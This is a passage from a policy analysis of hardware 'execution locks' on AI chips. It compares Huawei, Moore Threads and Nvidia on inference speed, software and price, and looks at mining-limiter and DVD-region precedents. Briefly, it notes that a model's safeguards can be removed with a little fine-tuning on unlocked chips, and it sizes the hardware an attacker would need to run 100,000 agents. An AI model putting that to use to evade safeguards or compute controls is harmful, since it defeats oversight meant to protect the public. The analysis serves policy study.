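The forecasts for 2025 were too low largely because Huawei had stockpiled more foreign dies and HBM than outsiders realised. McGuire doubled the highest public estimate to get an "aggressive" figure of 800,000, which turned out to be about right.

Bernstein made the opposite mistake and expected Nvidia to disappear from China faster than it has. Different definitions probably don't explain the error, because TMTPost gives Bernstein's estimate of Nvidia's 2025 share as 54%, almost the same as IDC's, though Tom's Hardware gives it as 40%, which would suggest a different measure. Bernstein's figure for Huawei may prove slightly more accurate over the full year, but its figure for Nvidia will almost certainly stay too low, because the 678,000 accelerators Nvidia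 shipped in the first half are already about 14% of the roughly 4.8 million that IDC's growth forecast implies for all of 2026.

TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, clearly measures something different from IDC. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports TrendForce's estimate that foreign suppliers had 34% of China's AI server market in 2025, while in IDC's count Nvidia and AMD together had 59% of the accelerators. TrendForce's later forecast of 90% is hard to reconcile even with its own growth forecast. It expects shipments of high-end Chinese AI processors to rise by more than 83% in 2026. Chinese makers shipped 1.65 million accelerators in 2025, so growth at that rate would bring them to about 3 million, or 63% of the total IDC expects.

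For IDC's forecast to hold, shipment growth would have to accelerate sharply, with shipments in the second half of 2026 about 30% higher than a year earlier.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, the computing power it produces could remain at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In that year Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, or 99 times as much in total. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would have as much HBM as Nvidia but still produce only a ninth (11%) as much computing power.

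Huawei hopes to escape this with LogicFolding, a way of stacking layers of circuits. It says the method could match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031 using the lithography machines China already has. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip with LogicFolding to arrive in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to sell its own stacked chips.

The 1% figure is the most doubtful of these long-range estimates because it is based on HBM alone. The 750,000 accelerators that Huawei planned to make without HBM in 2026 would alone equal about 1.6% of Nvidia's output that year. Forecasters also underestimated Huawei by a factor of three or four in 2025. Even if Epoch AI's figure for 2028 is too low by a factor of four, Huawei would produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, roughly the same proportion as in 2026.

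## How well Chinese chips run open-weight models

Huawei's best accelerators are three to four years behind Nvidia's, and Chinese graphics cards also lag far behind. But a chip only has to be fast enough to run a forbidden open-weight model, which demands much less of it than training one. Huawei's accelerators already serve a large Chinese model to paying customers. Their disadvantage is greatest when many people use a chip at once, or when its owner has no engineers to get the software working.

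### Why training is harder than inference

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, or piece of a word, in the training data. Training a model with 27 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, but developers typically get less than half of that. At 40%, the job would take one H100 about 128 years, or 1,000 of them about seven weeks. The chips must exchange results constantly, so one faulty chip can hold up all the others.

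Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A 1,000-token answer from a 27-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 5 × 10^13 operations, or roughly a twentieth of a second of arithmetic on an H100. Training takes far more memory than inference, commonly about 16 bytes per parameter. For this model, that is 432 gigabytes, compared with 13.5 gigabytes for a compressed copy used for inference. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model skips the training because the developer has already done it.

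Chinese companies' experience fits this pattern. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed to complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Feng reported in June 2026 that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were still struggling with training (*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*).

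Refining a finished model is easier than training one from scratch. A DeepSeek model had been refined on Huawei chips by then, as Feng's title indicates. Baidu had also continued a model's training on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025). This matters for an execution lock because removing a model's safeguards takes only a little further training, and unlocked chips that cannot train a leading model may still be good enough for that.

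### The speed limit for one user

With a single user, a chip has to read every weight that the calculation uses again for each new token. This puts a ceiling on its speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

The rule applies only if the model fits in the chip's memory. A model that doesn't fit has to load some of its weights from the computer's main memory, which is usually much slower.

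A dense model with 27 billion parameters at 4 bits (half a byte) each has 13.5 gigabytes of weights. Moore Threads' S80 gaming card has 16 gigabytes of memory, which transfers 14 gigabits a second over each of 256 connections, or 448 gigabytes a second in total. Because a dense model uses all its weights for every token, this bandwidth allows at most about 33 tokens a second.

Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory with 512 data connections. Videocard Benchmarks' *Moore Threads MTT S80 vs GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) lists its memory clock as 1,750 megahertz. Memory of this type transfers 16 bits per connection in each cycle, or 28 gigabits a second, so the card's bandwidth is 1,792 gigabytes a second. That limits the card to about 133 tokens a second, four times the S80's limit.

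People read about four words a second, so even 33 tokens a second is fast enough for conversation. The difference in speed matters more when a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. At their maximum speeds, the S80 would take five minutes to generate 10,000 tokens and the RTX 5090 would take 75 seconds.

The S80's arithmetic would allow much higher speeds. TechSpot's *Moore Threads teases gaming GPU with up to 64GB of VRAM* (2026) lists a claimed 14.7 trillion operations a second, enough for about 270 tokens a second from this model, so the card would spend most of its time waiting for memory. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026) found the same problem in the Hailo-10H, a small accelerator rated at 40 trillion operations a second. The chip generated only 6.9 tokens a second in the test because its memory could not deliver the weights any faster.

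Many large open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, are mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Such a model with 160 billion parameters, 10 billion of them used per token, would take up 80 gigabytes at 4 bits. That is too much for any gaming card, but a chip running the model would read only 5 gigabytes per token. An accelerator with plenty of memory and modest bandwidth can therefore run it quickly. Huawei's cheaper Ascend 950PR, with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, could generate at most 320 tokens a second.

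### Graphics scores and real speeds

The S80 looks much worse in graphics tests, scoring 2,423 in the PassMark benchmark against 38,970 for the RTX 5090, a sixteenfold gap. A graphics score depends heavily on arithmetic, on circuits that only draw images, and on drivers that Moore Threads has had less time to improve.

The individual results suggest that drivers are a large part of the problem. With DirectX 9 games software, the RTX 5090 is four times as fast as the S80, which is exactly the ratio of the two cards' bandwidths. With DirectX 10 it is 57 times as fast, and with DirectX 12 about 11 times. Hardware alone would be unlikely to produce such an erratic pattern. In PassMark's test of general calculation, which is closer to AI work, the RTX 5090 is less than nine times as fast. The S80's scores come from only 10 samples, compared with 9,816 for the RTX 5090, so a few badly configured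 computers could have distorted them.

Neither card will reach its ceiling for text generation. Memory rarely delivers its full rated bandwidth, and for every new token the chip has to read both the weights and the key-value cache, a record of the conversation so far. If the cache grows to 2 gigabytes, the S80's ceiling falls from 33 to 29 tokens a second. The weights can also take up more than 4 bits per parameter, since 4-bit formats usually store extra scaling numbers. At 4.5 bits per parameter, the example model takes up 15.2 gigabytes and barely fits on the S80.

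Arithmetic speed usually limits how fast a chip can process a long prompt, because the chip can handle many of the prompt's tokens together each time it reads the weights. Engineers call this stage prefill, and the generation of new tokens decode. A prompt of 98,000 tokens, realistic for an AI agent working through a lot of code, would take the S80 about six minutes at its claimed speed. An owner might accept that wait once, but it would make the card frustrating for agents.

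Software can also raise speeds above the simple ceiling. In speculative decoding, a quick method guesses several tokens ahead, and the full model checks them all in a single pass. If three guesses are right, the chip produces at least three tokens from one reading of the weights. DeepSeek uses this method in its own service, so speeds above the ceiling are not necessarily errors.

### When many people share a chip

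A chip in a data centre usually handles many conversations at once, and one reading of the weights can serve all of them. Each extra conversation adds arithmetic but hardly any reading of weights, so with enough conversations arithmetic speed becomes the limit, and Nvidia's lead in it matters more.

Huawei's Ascend 950DT can read 4 terabytes a second from memory and do 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 4-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI. It takes about 3.4 milliseconds to read the 27-billion-parameter model and 0.027 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for each user's next token. With about 125 users, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. The two times are equal on Nvidia's B300 at about 420 users. The B300 is at most twice as fast as the 950DT with a few users, but 6.75 times as fast with 420 or more.

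That calculation leaves out the key-value cache. If an attacker wanted to run 100,000 agents with this model, each with 1 gigabyte of cache, a 950DT with 144 gigabytes of memory could hold about 130 of them, so the attacker would need about 770 chips. A B300 has 288 gigabytes and could hold about 270 agents, so the attacker would need about 365. Either chip would take about 36 milliseconds to read through its full memory, which limits each agent to about 28 tokens a second. Huawei's disadvantage is therefore close to twofold again when conversations are long.

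The attacker would need less than 0.1% of the accelerators Huawei is expected to make in 2026. A more capable model would need several times as many chips because its weights and cache would both be larger. Even so, the speed of Huawei's chips is a weak obstacle to such an attack. The difficulty of obtaining hundreds or thousands of them is more serious.

### Huawei's accelerators compared with Nvidia's

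The table gives the ceiling for one user running the 27-billion-parameter model. Most of the accelerators' specifications come from Epoch AI. Those for the Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, come from ServerNews' *Huawei Ascend 960DT AI accelerators with 288 GB of memory* (2026, in Russian).

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Ceiling (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads S80 | 16 GB | 0.45 | 33 |
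| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 | 119 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1.8 | 133 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 | 237 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 | 248 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4 | 296 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 | 593 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | 288 GB | 9.6 | 711 |

The 950PR, which makes up about half of Huawei's expected output for 2026, reads its memory more slowly than an RTX 5090 gaming card but can hold a model four times as large. Huawei designed it for prefill, which needs less bandwidth, and saves its scarce high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT. Epoch AI expects the 950DTs shipping in 2026 to have only 96 gigabytes of memory, with the same bandwidth as the 144-gigabyte version.

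Huawei's chips do much worse in comparisons of raw processing power. McGuire calculated in December 2025 that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI's figures are similar, at about seven times now and 17.5 times next year. McGuire's first figure is lower partly because Huawei's best chip at the time was the 910C, which has more processing power than the newer 950 by McGuire's measure.

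The forecasts for 2027 are probably too high, because Huawei has since accelerated the plans that McGuire used. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the 960PR will do 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as expected. Nvidia's schedule has also slipped a little. Epoch AI cites reports that the densest systems with Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chips will not arrive until 2028.

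For a single user, the gap in bandwidth matters more than the gap in arithmetic, and it is growing slowly. The B300 has twice the bandwidth of the 950DT, and Nvidia's Rubin, at 22 terabytes a second, will have 2.3 times that of the 960DT. A seventeenfold lead in arithmetic would matter a great deal to a company training a new model, but someone running a downloaded model might notice only that answers took about twice as long.

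Specifications are also a poor guide to how much of a chip's computing power its software can use. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, according to McGuire, though the two chips have similar specifications.

### DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips

The best measurements come from DeepSeek's own service. On 1 December 2026 the company released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 chips, along with figures from two hours of real traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds and that each conversation then received about 138 tokens a second, much faster than anyone can read.

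The short wait depended on caching. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, but DeepSeek had already processed most of them in earlier requests and kept the results. Ifeng's *DeepSeek opens its inference code for Ascend* (2026, in Chinese) gives the share as 97.2%, which leaves about 2,800 new tokens per request. Each chip can process about 26,000 new tokens a second, so one chip can process these in about a tenth of a second. A completely new prompt of the same length would take one chip nearly four seconds, although DeepSeek could divide the work among several chips.

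CFi's *DeepSeek's Ascend inference reaches scale* (2026, in Chinese) reports that DeepSeek also compared the 950DT with another platform. The article doesn't name the platform, but it was probably an Nvidia Blackwell chip, since DeepSeek's software supports only Blackwell and Ascend.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT as a share of the rival |
|---|---|
| Speed of one conversation when the system is lightly loaded | 94% |
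| Total decode output per chip | 42% |
| Total prefill output per chip | 33% |

If the rival was a B300, the decode result is close to the 50% expected from the two chips' bandwidths, but the prefill result is considerably better for Huawei than the 15% expected from their 4-bit arithmetic speeds. Nvidia's chip may have been using less of its theoretical computing power, or DeepSeek may have done much of the calculation at a higher precision.

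The 94% figure, which corresponds to 332 tokens a second on the 950DT, is probably too flattering. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reported 848 tokens a second for one session on a rack of Nvidia's GB300s, up from 596 about a month earlier. EconoTimes is not a specialist publication and the test conditions may have differed, so the comparison is rough. But if the result is right, a single conversation can run about two and a half times as fast on Nvidia's system.

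### Cost, clusters and power

The same data allow a rough cost comparison. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, each Ascend chip earned 117.9 yuan an hour, while each chip on the comparison platform earned 318.1 yuan. These figures are revenues, so the lower one is a disadvantage for Huawei. At the same price per token, a chip that earns 37% as much has produced about 37% as many tokens. CFi's *Ascend 950DT takes on inference for DeepSeek's large model* (2026, in Chinese) mistakenly presents the lower figure as a cost advantage.

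Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At half the price and 37% of the output, the 950DT would cost about 35% more for the same amount of work. If those prices are right and buyers could get the chips, a lock would not have to make Nvidia's chips much less attractive before Huawei's became competitive for this model. However, Huawei hasn't published an official price, and the calculation leaves out the cost of servers, electricity and engineers.

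Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, whereas Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 chips in one rack. CloudMatrix has about twice the total memory bandwidth of an NVL72 with B300s. The planned Atlas SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips, would match about 17 of Nvidia's racks in 4-bit arithmetic, but its processors alone would fill 128 racks.

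These totals overstate what the larger systems can do. In an NVL72, any chip can communicate with any other at full speed. Huawei cannot provide that for 8,192 chips, so it arranges them in groups, and messages between distant groups share connections that can get congested. Mixture-of-experts models suit this design fairly well, because their experts can sit on different chips and exchange small messages. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive, but thinks there is too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that these systems make up for Huawei's weaker chips.

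More chips also use more electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 draws nearly four times as much power as an NVL72 and gets about half as much memory bandwidth per watt. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) shows a 950PR drawing 203 watts with no program running.

Electricity would still be a minor expense for anyone who wanted to avoid a lock. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip that drew one kilowatt all year would use less than $900 of electricity, compared with a $20,000 purchase price. Power is a bigger problem for someone who needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, since the local grid may not be able to supply them.

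### Cards for personal computers

Tests of Chinese consumer cards mostly measure games. Moore Threads' S90, a more powerful relative of the S80, performed about as well as Nvidia's mid-range RTX 4060 in results that technology influencers leaked. TechNode reports that the S90 ran the game *Naraka: Bladepoint* at 43 frames a second, against 42 for the Nvidia card, and scored higher in three other benchmarks. The results are respectable for a card that Moore Threads had planned to release two years earlier, but they don't show how fast the S90 runs an AI model.

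Reports also disagree about the S90's memory. Peddie's *Moore Threads’ MUSA GPU tested* lists 48 gigabytes, while Mujtaba's *Moore Threads Unveils The Lushan Gaming & Huashan AI GPUs* lists 16. Peddie's figure may come from the S4000, a 48-gigabyte AI accelerator that uses the same chip architecture. The difference matters because memory limits the size of the model a card can hold. At 4 bits per parameter, a 16-gigabyte card can hold a model with roughly 27 billion parameters, and a 48-gigabyte card can hold one with about 90 billion.

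Huawei's Atlas 300I Duo is an inference card for servers that also fits in some desktop computers. It has up to 96 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as an RTX 5090, but its bandwidth is only 408 gigabytes a second, split between two processors. The 27-billion-parameter model could run at no more than about 30 tokens a second if both processors shared the work perfectly, or about 15 if only one ran it. A dense model with 120 billion parameters would fit, but could not exceed 7 tokens a second. A mixture-of-experts model of the same size could run several times faster, so cards like this suit such models better than their bandwidth suggests. The card has no fans and relies on a server's airflow, so a home user would have to arrange cooling.

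Lisuan, a newer Chinese company, announced two graphics cards in 2025, the 7G106 with 12 gigabytes of memory and the 7G105 with 24. Only the 7G105 has enough memory to hold the 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, with room left for a long conversation. The performance figures at the launch came from Lisuan itself and mainly concerned graphics.

A buyer who wants a powerful card for private use would therefore choose Nvidia's unless it had a lock. In that case, the S80 could still run a mid-sized model at a usable speed, and the larger Chinese cards could hold models too big for the S80.

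### Moore Threads' Lushan

Moore Threads announced a new gaming chip called Lushan in December 2025 and is expected to reveal the product on 29 December 2026, at its developer conference in Beijing. The company claims that Lushan will be 15 times as fast as its S80 card in demanding games and 50 times as fast at ray tracing, a method of simulating light. It also claims 64 times the AI computing power and four times the memory.

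The widely reported figure of 64 gigabytes is an inference, reached by multiplying the S80's 16 gigabytes by four. *Moore Threads' next 'Lushan' gaming GPU could pack a record 64GB* (Downing, 2026) adds that a product manager has claimed record memory for a consumer card, which would require more than the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes. That makes 64 plausible, but the company could reserve its largest memory for an expensive version.

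A card with 64 gigabytes of memory could hold a model of about 120 billion parameters at 4 bits. The model's speed would depend on memory bandwidth, which none of the claimed improvements covers. If Lushan's bandwidth were still 448 gigabytes a second, its ceiling for the smaller model would be 33 tokens a second, the same as the S80's, despite the claimed 64-fold increase in AI computing power. TechSpot expects Lushan to use GDDR6, an older kind of graphics memory than the RTX 5090's. With 512 connections at 20 gigabits a second each, which is fast for GDDR6, the bandwidth would be 1,280 gigabytes a second and the ceiling about 95 tokens a second.

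Part of the 64-fold increase may come from a change in how the company counts operations. The new architecture supports 4-bit arithmetic, and a chip can do many more operations a second on 4-bit numbers than on the 32-bit numbers used for the S80's rating. Faster arithmetic should help most with long prompts. If the S80's six-minute wait for a 98,000-token prompt fell even tenfold, Lushan would be far more practical for running agents.

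Lushan could matter a good deal to an execution lock on consumer cards because it might be the first unlocked gaming card that can hold more of a model than Nvidia's best. Independent tests still need to confirm its speed. The S80 also had strong specifications, but it disappointed reviewers at launch.

### What CUDA provides and its Chinese rivals lack

A model is a file of weights plus instructions for a calculation. To run it quickly, a chip needs small programs called kernels for each step, such as multiplying two matrices, along with software to manage memory and pass data between chips. Nvidia has developed these for CUDA since 2007, and most AI developers write and test their programs on it first. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018, and Moore Threads has its own, called MUSA.

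When a kernel is missing or poor, the model may run slowly, crash or give wrong answers, even on a chip powerful enough to run it. Epoch AI notes that the choice of inference software can change performance more than tenfold on identical hardware. The software gap can therefore be larger than the hardware gap.

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes an outside user's experience with Ascend chips. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with 16 Ascend 910 chips to grade the answers of 20 other models, each of which had answered tens of thousands of questions. Yu also ran a version that could interpret images and took up about 540 gigabytes.

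Both systems eventually worked. The image version scored 57.8% on MMMU, a test of questions about pictures, and matched or exceeded the results of the reference software. But this took 12 changes to the source code of the software that connects the chips to vLLM, a popular program for serving models. Yu also had to turn off several speed optimizations because they gave wrong results or caused failures. One fault was particularly dangerous because it corrupted the model's output without a crash, so the user may not notice it.

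The chips sometimes stopped with memory errors under sustained load, so Yu added a program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Total output peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six streams, dozens of requests were waiting and each stream was about five times slower.

Yu tested one server with an older generation of chips and an early version of the software, and chose models that use some of the software's least developed parts, so the results are not a fair measure of Huawei's newest chips. Yu expects later releases to fix several of the faults. The study is better evidence of how much skill the work takes. A company with good engineers could repeat it, but a small group that wanted to run a forbidden model might well give up, or rent a system someone else had already set up.

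Unlike Huawei, Moore Threads designed its software, MUSA, to resemble CUDA closely, so programmers can convert much of their CUDA code instead of rewriting it. Llama.cpp, a free program for running compressed models on personal computers, supports both MUSA and Huawei's CANN. Someone with an S80 can therefore try a common model at home without writing kernels, though performance may be well below what the card can achieve. Peddie reports an 80% gain in graphics performance over earlier versions of Moore Threads' products, much of it from better drivers.

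### How Chinese developers are narrowing the software gap

Chinese AI companies have a strong reason to improve this software because they cannot buy as many Nvidia chips as they want. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-weight models, reports that DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp ran on Huawei's and Cambricon's chips from the day of its release in 2025. DeepSeek had also designed the 8-bit number format of its V3.1 model for the next generation of Chinese chips. So chipmakers now adapt their software to the models, and developers help by designing models that suit the chips.

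In September 2025, Huawei promised to publish the source code of CANN's operators, and to release that of other core Ascend software by December. It also promised outside developers computing power and 30,000 development boards a year. Open code lets users such as Yu find and fix faults themselves instead of waiting for Huawei.

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of the libraries that make its models run fast. It also added support for Ascend to TileLang, which lets programmers write a kernel once and compile it for different makers' chips, reducing the work needed for each new chip. In October it released DeepInfer, its complete system for serving its models, and in December it released the version that runs its live service on Ascend. Bu's *DeepSeek fully opens its inference framework* (in Chinese) describes how the system sends prefill to ordinary eight-chip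 servers and decode to groups of 64 to 128 chips. The system can also keep the results of earlier prompts for up to a week. Any company with enough Ascend chips can now copy these methods for free.

Users who don't want DeepSeek's whole system can instead run DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Huawei hardware with SGLang, another popular program for serving models. SGLang's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* gives tested configurations for 8 and 16 accelerator cards that produce a token every 50 milliseconds, or 20 tokens a second, for each user. That is slow compared with DeepSeek's own results, but operators can start from a working configuration.

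Experts disagree about how far Huawei's software has caught up with Nvidia's. Shan and Patel, who ran low-level tests on a 950PR, call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's CANN is still years behind Nvidia's CUDA, and notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can get it. Shan and Patel have the better evidence for DeepSeek's models on Huawei's newest accelerators, where the software is already good enough for a large commercial service. Yu's difficulties show that Epoch AI's judgement better fits the wider range of models and chips.

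This uneven progress weakens an execution lock, because the popular Chinese open-weight models that run best on Huawei's unlocked chips are also among those Washington would most want to block. DeepInfer supports both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, so a company that already uses it would need relatively little new software to switch between them. Modified models may need much more work. Many of Yu's 12 changes were needed only because that version of DeepSeek's model could also interpret images.

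## Whether buyers would switch to unlocked hardware

A buyer gains from an unlocked chip only if the lock blocks something the buyer wants to do, and the gain has to outweigh what the buyer loses in speed, software and price. As a formula, a buyer switches if

B > S + W + P

Here B is the value of the blocked uses, S is the cost of slower hardware, W is the cost of weaker software and P is any extra price, each totaled over the chip's life. P is negative if the unlocked chip is cheaper. B includes only what the buyer can't get more easily another way, such as by renting an unlocked chip for a weekend or using an approved model that does nearly the same job.

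Many buyers would lose nothing at first by choosing a locked chip but might worry that the lock would harm them later. For them, B is the chance of that harm multiplied by its size. Huawei's 950DT may cost about 35% more than Nvidia's B300 for the same work, so a company that planned to spend $40 million on B300s would pay about $14 million extra, plus the cost of adapting its software. If the company saw a 5% chance that the lock would one day stop its work, the stoppage would have to cost it at least $280 million to justify switching. For a defence ministry that faced the same extra cost but put the chance at 50%, a loss of at least $28 million would be enough.

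### Which buyers would leave

For most gamers B is close to zero, because an execution lock doesn't affect games. S and W are large, since Chinese cards are much slower in games and have worse drivers. Some gamers would resent the lock on principle, but few would give up most of their frame rate over it.

Most companies that use approved models would also stay with locked hardware. Switching would spare them the risk that the approving body withdraws its approval or that a fault blocks a legitimate model. Their largest cost would be moving working systems from CUDA to unfamiliar software and retraining the engineers who run them.

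For people who modify models, B depends largely on how the rule treats modified versions. If a chip accepted only the exact file that the developer released, a possibility raised in the LessWrong post, a university group that had fine-tuned 200 versions of a model could run none of them. B would then be nearly the whole value of the chip. If the rule exempted models below some level of capability, B would fall to almost nothing for most of these users. The approving body can therefore largely decide how many of them have a reason to switch.

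Buyers worried about privacy or foreign control are harder to satisfy, because approving more models would not reduce either fear. A lock doesn't have to report what its owner runs, but the owner may be unable to check that it doesn't. A foreign government may also fear losing its computing power in a crisis.

Malicious users often have the highest B and the lowest costs. A gang that expected to earn $500,000 from a cyberattack wouldn't abandon it over a $20,000 accelerator, and it could tolerate a chip that took twice as long. Software problems would stop some malicious users, because a person who can follow instructions for an Nvidia card may give up if they can't fix a failing program on an Ascend chip. The lock would therefore work best against casual misuse.

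Strong sales of locked chips would be poor evidence that the lock worked, because the users it is meant to stop could switch to unlocked chips while almost everyone else stayed. Suppose a million people buy graphics cards each year and 1,000 of them want to run forbidden models. If only those 1,000 switch, the participating makers lose 0.1% of their customers, too few to notice in their sales figures. Yet the lock would no longer restrain anyone it was designed for, unless they needed more computing power than outside makers could supply.

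### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that it had deliberately made worse at mining Ethereum, and its main rival refused to do the same. Ethereum is a cryptocurrency that at the time paid people to run repetitive computations that secured its record of transactions. Graphics cards were good at this, and miners bought so many that gamers struggled to find any. Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners and speculators bought about 700,000 cards in the first three months of 2021, a quarter of those shipped, according to Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021* (2021).

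Nvidia announced the limiter that February in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*. Drivers for its new RTX 3060 card would recognise Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. In May, the company extended the limit to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate", but left the RTX 3090, its most expensive card, without a limit. An AMD product manager ruled out a similar limit in March, saying "We will not be blocking any workload", according to PC Gamer's *AMD refuses to limit cryptocurrency mining*.

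Anyone who wanted to mine could therefore buy a limited Nvidia card, look for an older unlimited one or switch to AMD. TechSpot's *GPU Pricing 2021 Update* (2021) gives average eBay prices for new cards, which offer some idea of what buyers did.

| Card | Cards with the limiter in August 2021 | June price | August price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 3060 Ti | Most | $1,255 | $952 | −24% |
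| Nvidia RTX 3080 | Most | $1,948 | $1,643 | −16% |
| Nvidia RTX 3070 | Some | $1,261 | $1,228 | −3% |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 | None | $2,962 | $2,607 | −12% |
| AMD RX 6800 XT | None | $1,450 | $1,268 | −13% |
| AMD RX 6700 XT | None | $907 | $793 | −13% |

Prices fell most for the two models that had mostly moved to limited versions. If miners had switched to AMD in large numbers, its cards should have held their value better than Nvidia's RTX 3090, which had no limiter, but prices for both fell by about the same amount.

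Miners paid more for Nvidia cards without a limiter on mining speed. In August, an RTX 3060 Ti with the limiter sold for around $850, and one without it sold for at least $1,250. By then people had partly defeated the limiter, so a limited card could mine at about 70% of full speed. The unlimited card was about 43% faster at mining and cost about 47% more, so the price for a given mining speed was almost the same on both. The two versions performed identically in games, so a gamer saved about $400 by choosing the limited card.

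Some miners kept their limited cards and switched to other coins, such as Ravencoin and Ergo, which TechSpot notes had become more profitable than Ethereum on some cards. Similarly, a user facing an execution lock might accept an approved model because it is nearly as useful as the forbidden one. The lock would then succeed if the approved model refused dangerous requests.

Miners were willing to use AMD cards. AMD's older RX 5700 XT was unusually good at mining, and in August it sold second-hand for $800, twice its original price and slightly more than a new RX 6700 XT, which was the better card for games. But AMD had few new cards to sell. Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023) includes a count from mid-2021 in which four AMD models together had 658 eBay sales, against 1,258 for Nvidia's RTX 3070 alone. The shortage may have kept miners with Nvidia as much as any preference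 did. Prices are also only indirect evidence, and a proper test would require data on how many miners bought each company's cards.

Nvidia said in its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* that it had "limited visibility" into how much cryptocurrency mining affected demand, even though nearly all its desktop gaming cards of that generation were by then shipping with a mining limiter. A maker of locked AI chips would have the same difficulty counting the customers it had driven away.

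Nvidia had tried to keep miners' business with separate mining cards, called CMPs, which could not display graphics. These earned $155 million in their first quarter, and Nvidia forecast $400 million for the next, according to its *NVDA Q1 2022 Earnings Call*. They actually earned $266 million, CryptoNewz (2022) reported. Revenue fell to $105 million and then $24 million over the following two quarters, according to Finance Magnates' *Nvidia Financial Report Released, Strong Results, -77% in Crypto Mining Chips Revenue*. One likely reason is that miners can sell ordinary cards to gamers when mining becomes unprofitable, but not CMPs. Buyers of AI chips may also care about resale, and a lock that narrowed the range of future buyers would lower a chip's second-hand value.

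None of this visibly hurt Nvidia, whose gaming revenue rose 61% to a record $12.46 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2022, according to the company's results. But this is weak evidence that customers will tolerate a lock, because cards were so scarce that Nvidia could have sold them in almost any form. Gamers also had a reason to welcome the limiter, since it made miners less likely to outbid them. An execution lock would free up few chips for other buyers, because most AI work would use approved models.

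The limiter did not end the shortage. In the first half of October 2021, Tom's Hardware found the RTX 3060 Ti selling for an average of $899, more than twice its list price of $400. TechSpot blamed causes including scarce components, shipping problems and tariffs. About a year after Nvidia introduced the limiter, others defeated it completely, as reported in PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*.

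In September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining, which made the limiter pointless. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2023) estimates that at least 12% of Ethereum's former mining power was still being used to mine other coins, although mining had become almost ten times less profitable. Higher costs drove most miners out. Of those who stayed, some were speculating on future prices, others used the heat from their computers, and a few continued out of conviction. Some users of forbidden models would probably also persist despite higher costs.

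### DVD region codes and cheap players

Unlimited graphics cards cost more than limited ones, but unlocked DVD players were often cheaper than locked ones. Film studios divided the world into six regions and put a code on most discs, so that a disc sold in Britain would not play on an American player. This let the studios release a film on DVD in one country while it was still in cinemas in another.

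Manufacturers did not want to sell a less useful player, but the studios controlled the films. Peter Yu explains in *Region Codes and the Territorial Mess* (2012) that the studios encrypted their discs and gave the means of decrypting them only to manufacturers who accepted a licence. The licence required region control. The ACCC, Australia's competition regulator, said this requirement applied to manufacturers worldwide. A company that refused the licence would have had a player that could not legally show Hollywood films.

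An execution lock would not provide this kind of leverage over outside makers, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on an unlocked chip without a key from its developer. Region-free players became common even though the studios had more leverage than a licensing regime would have.

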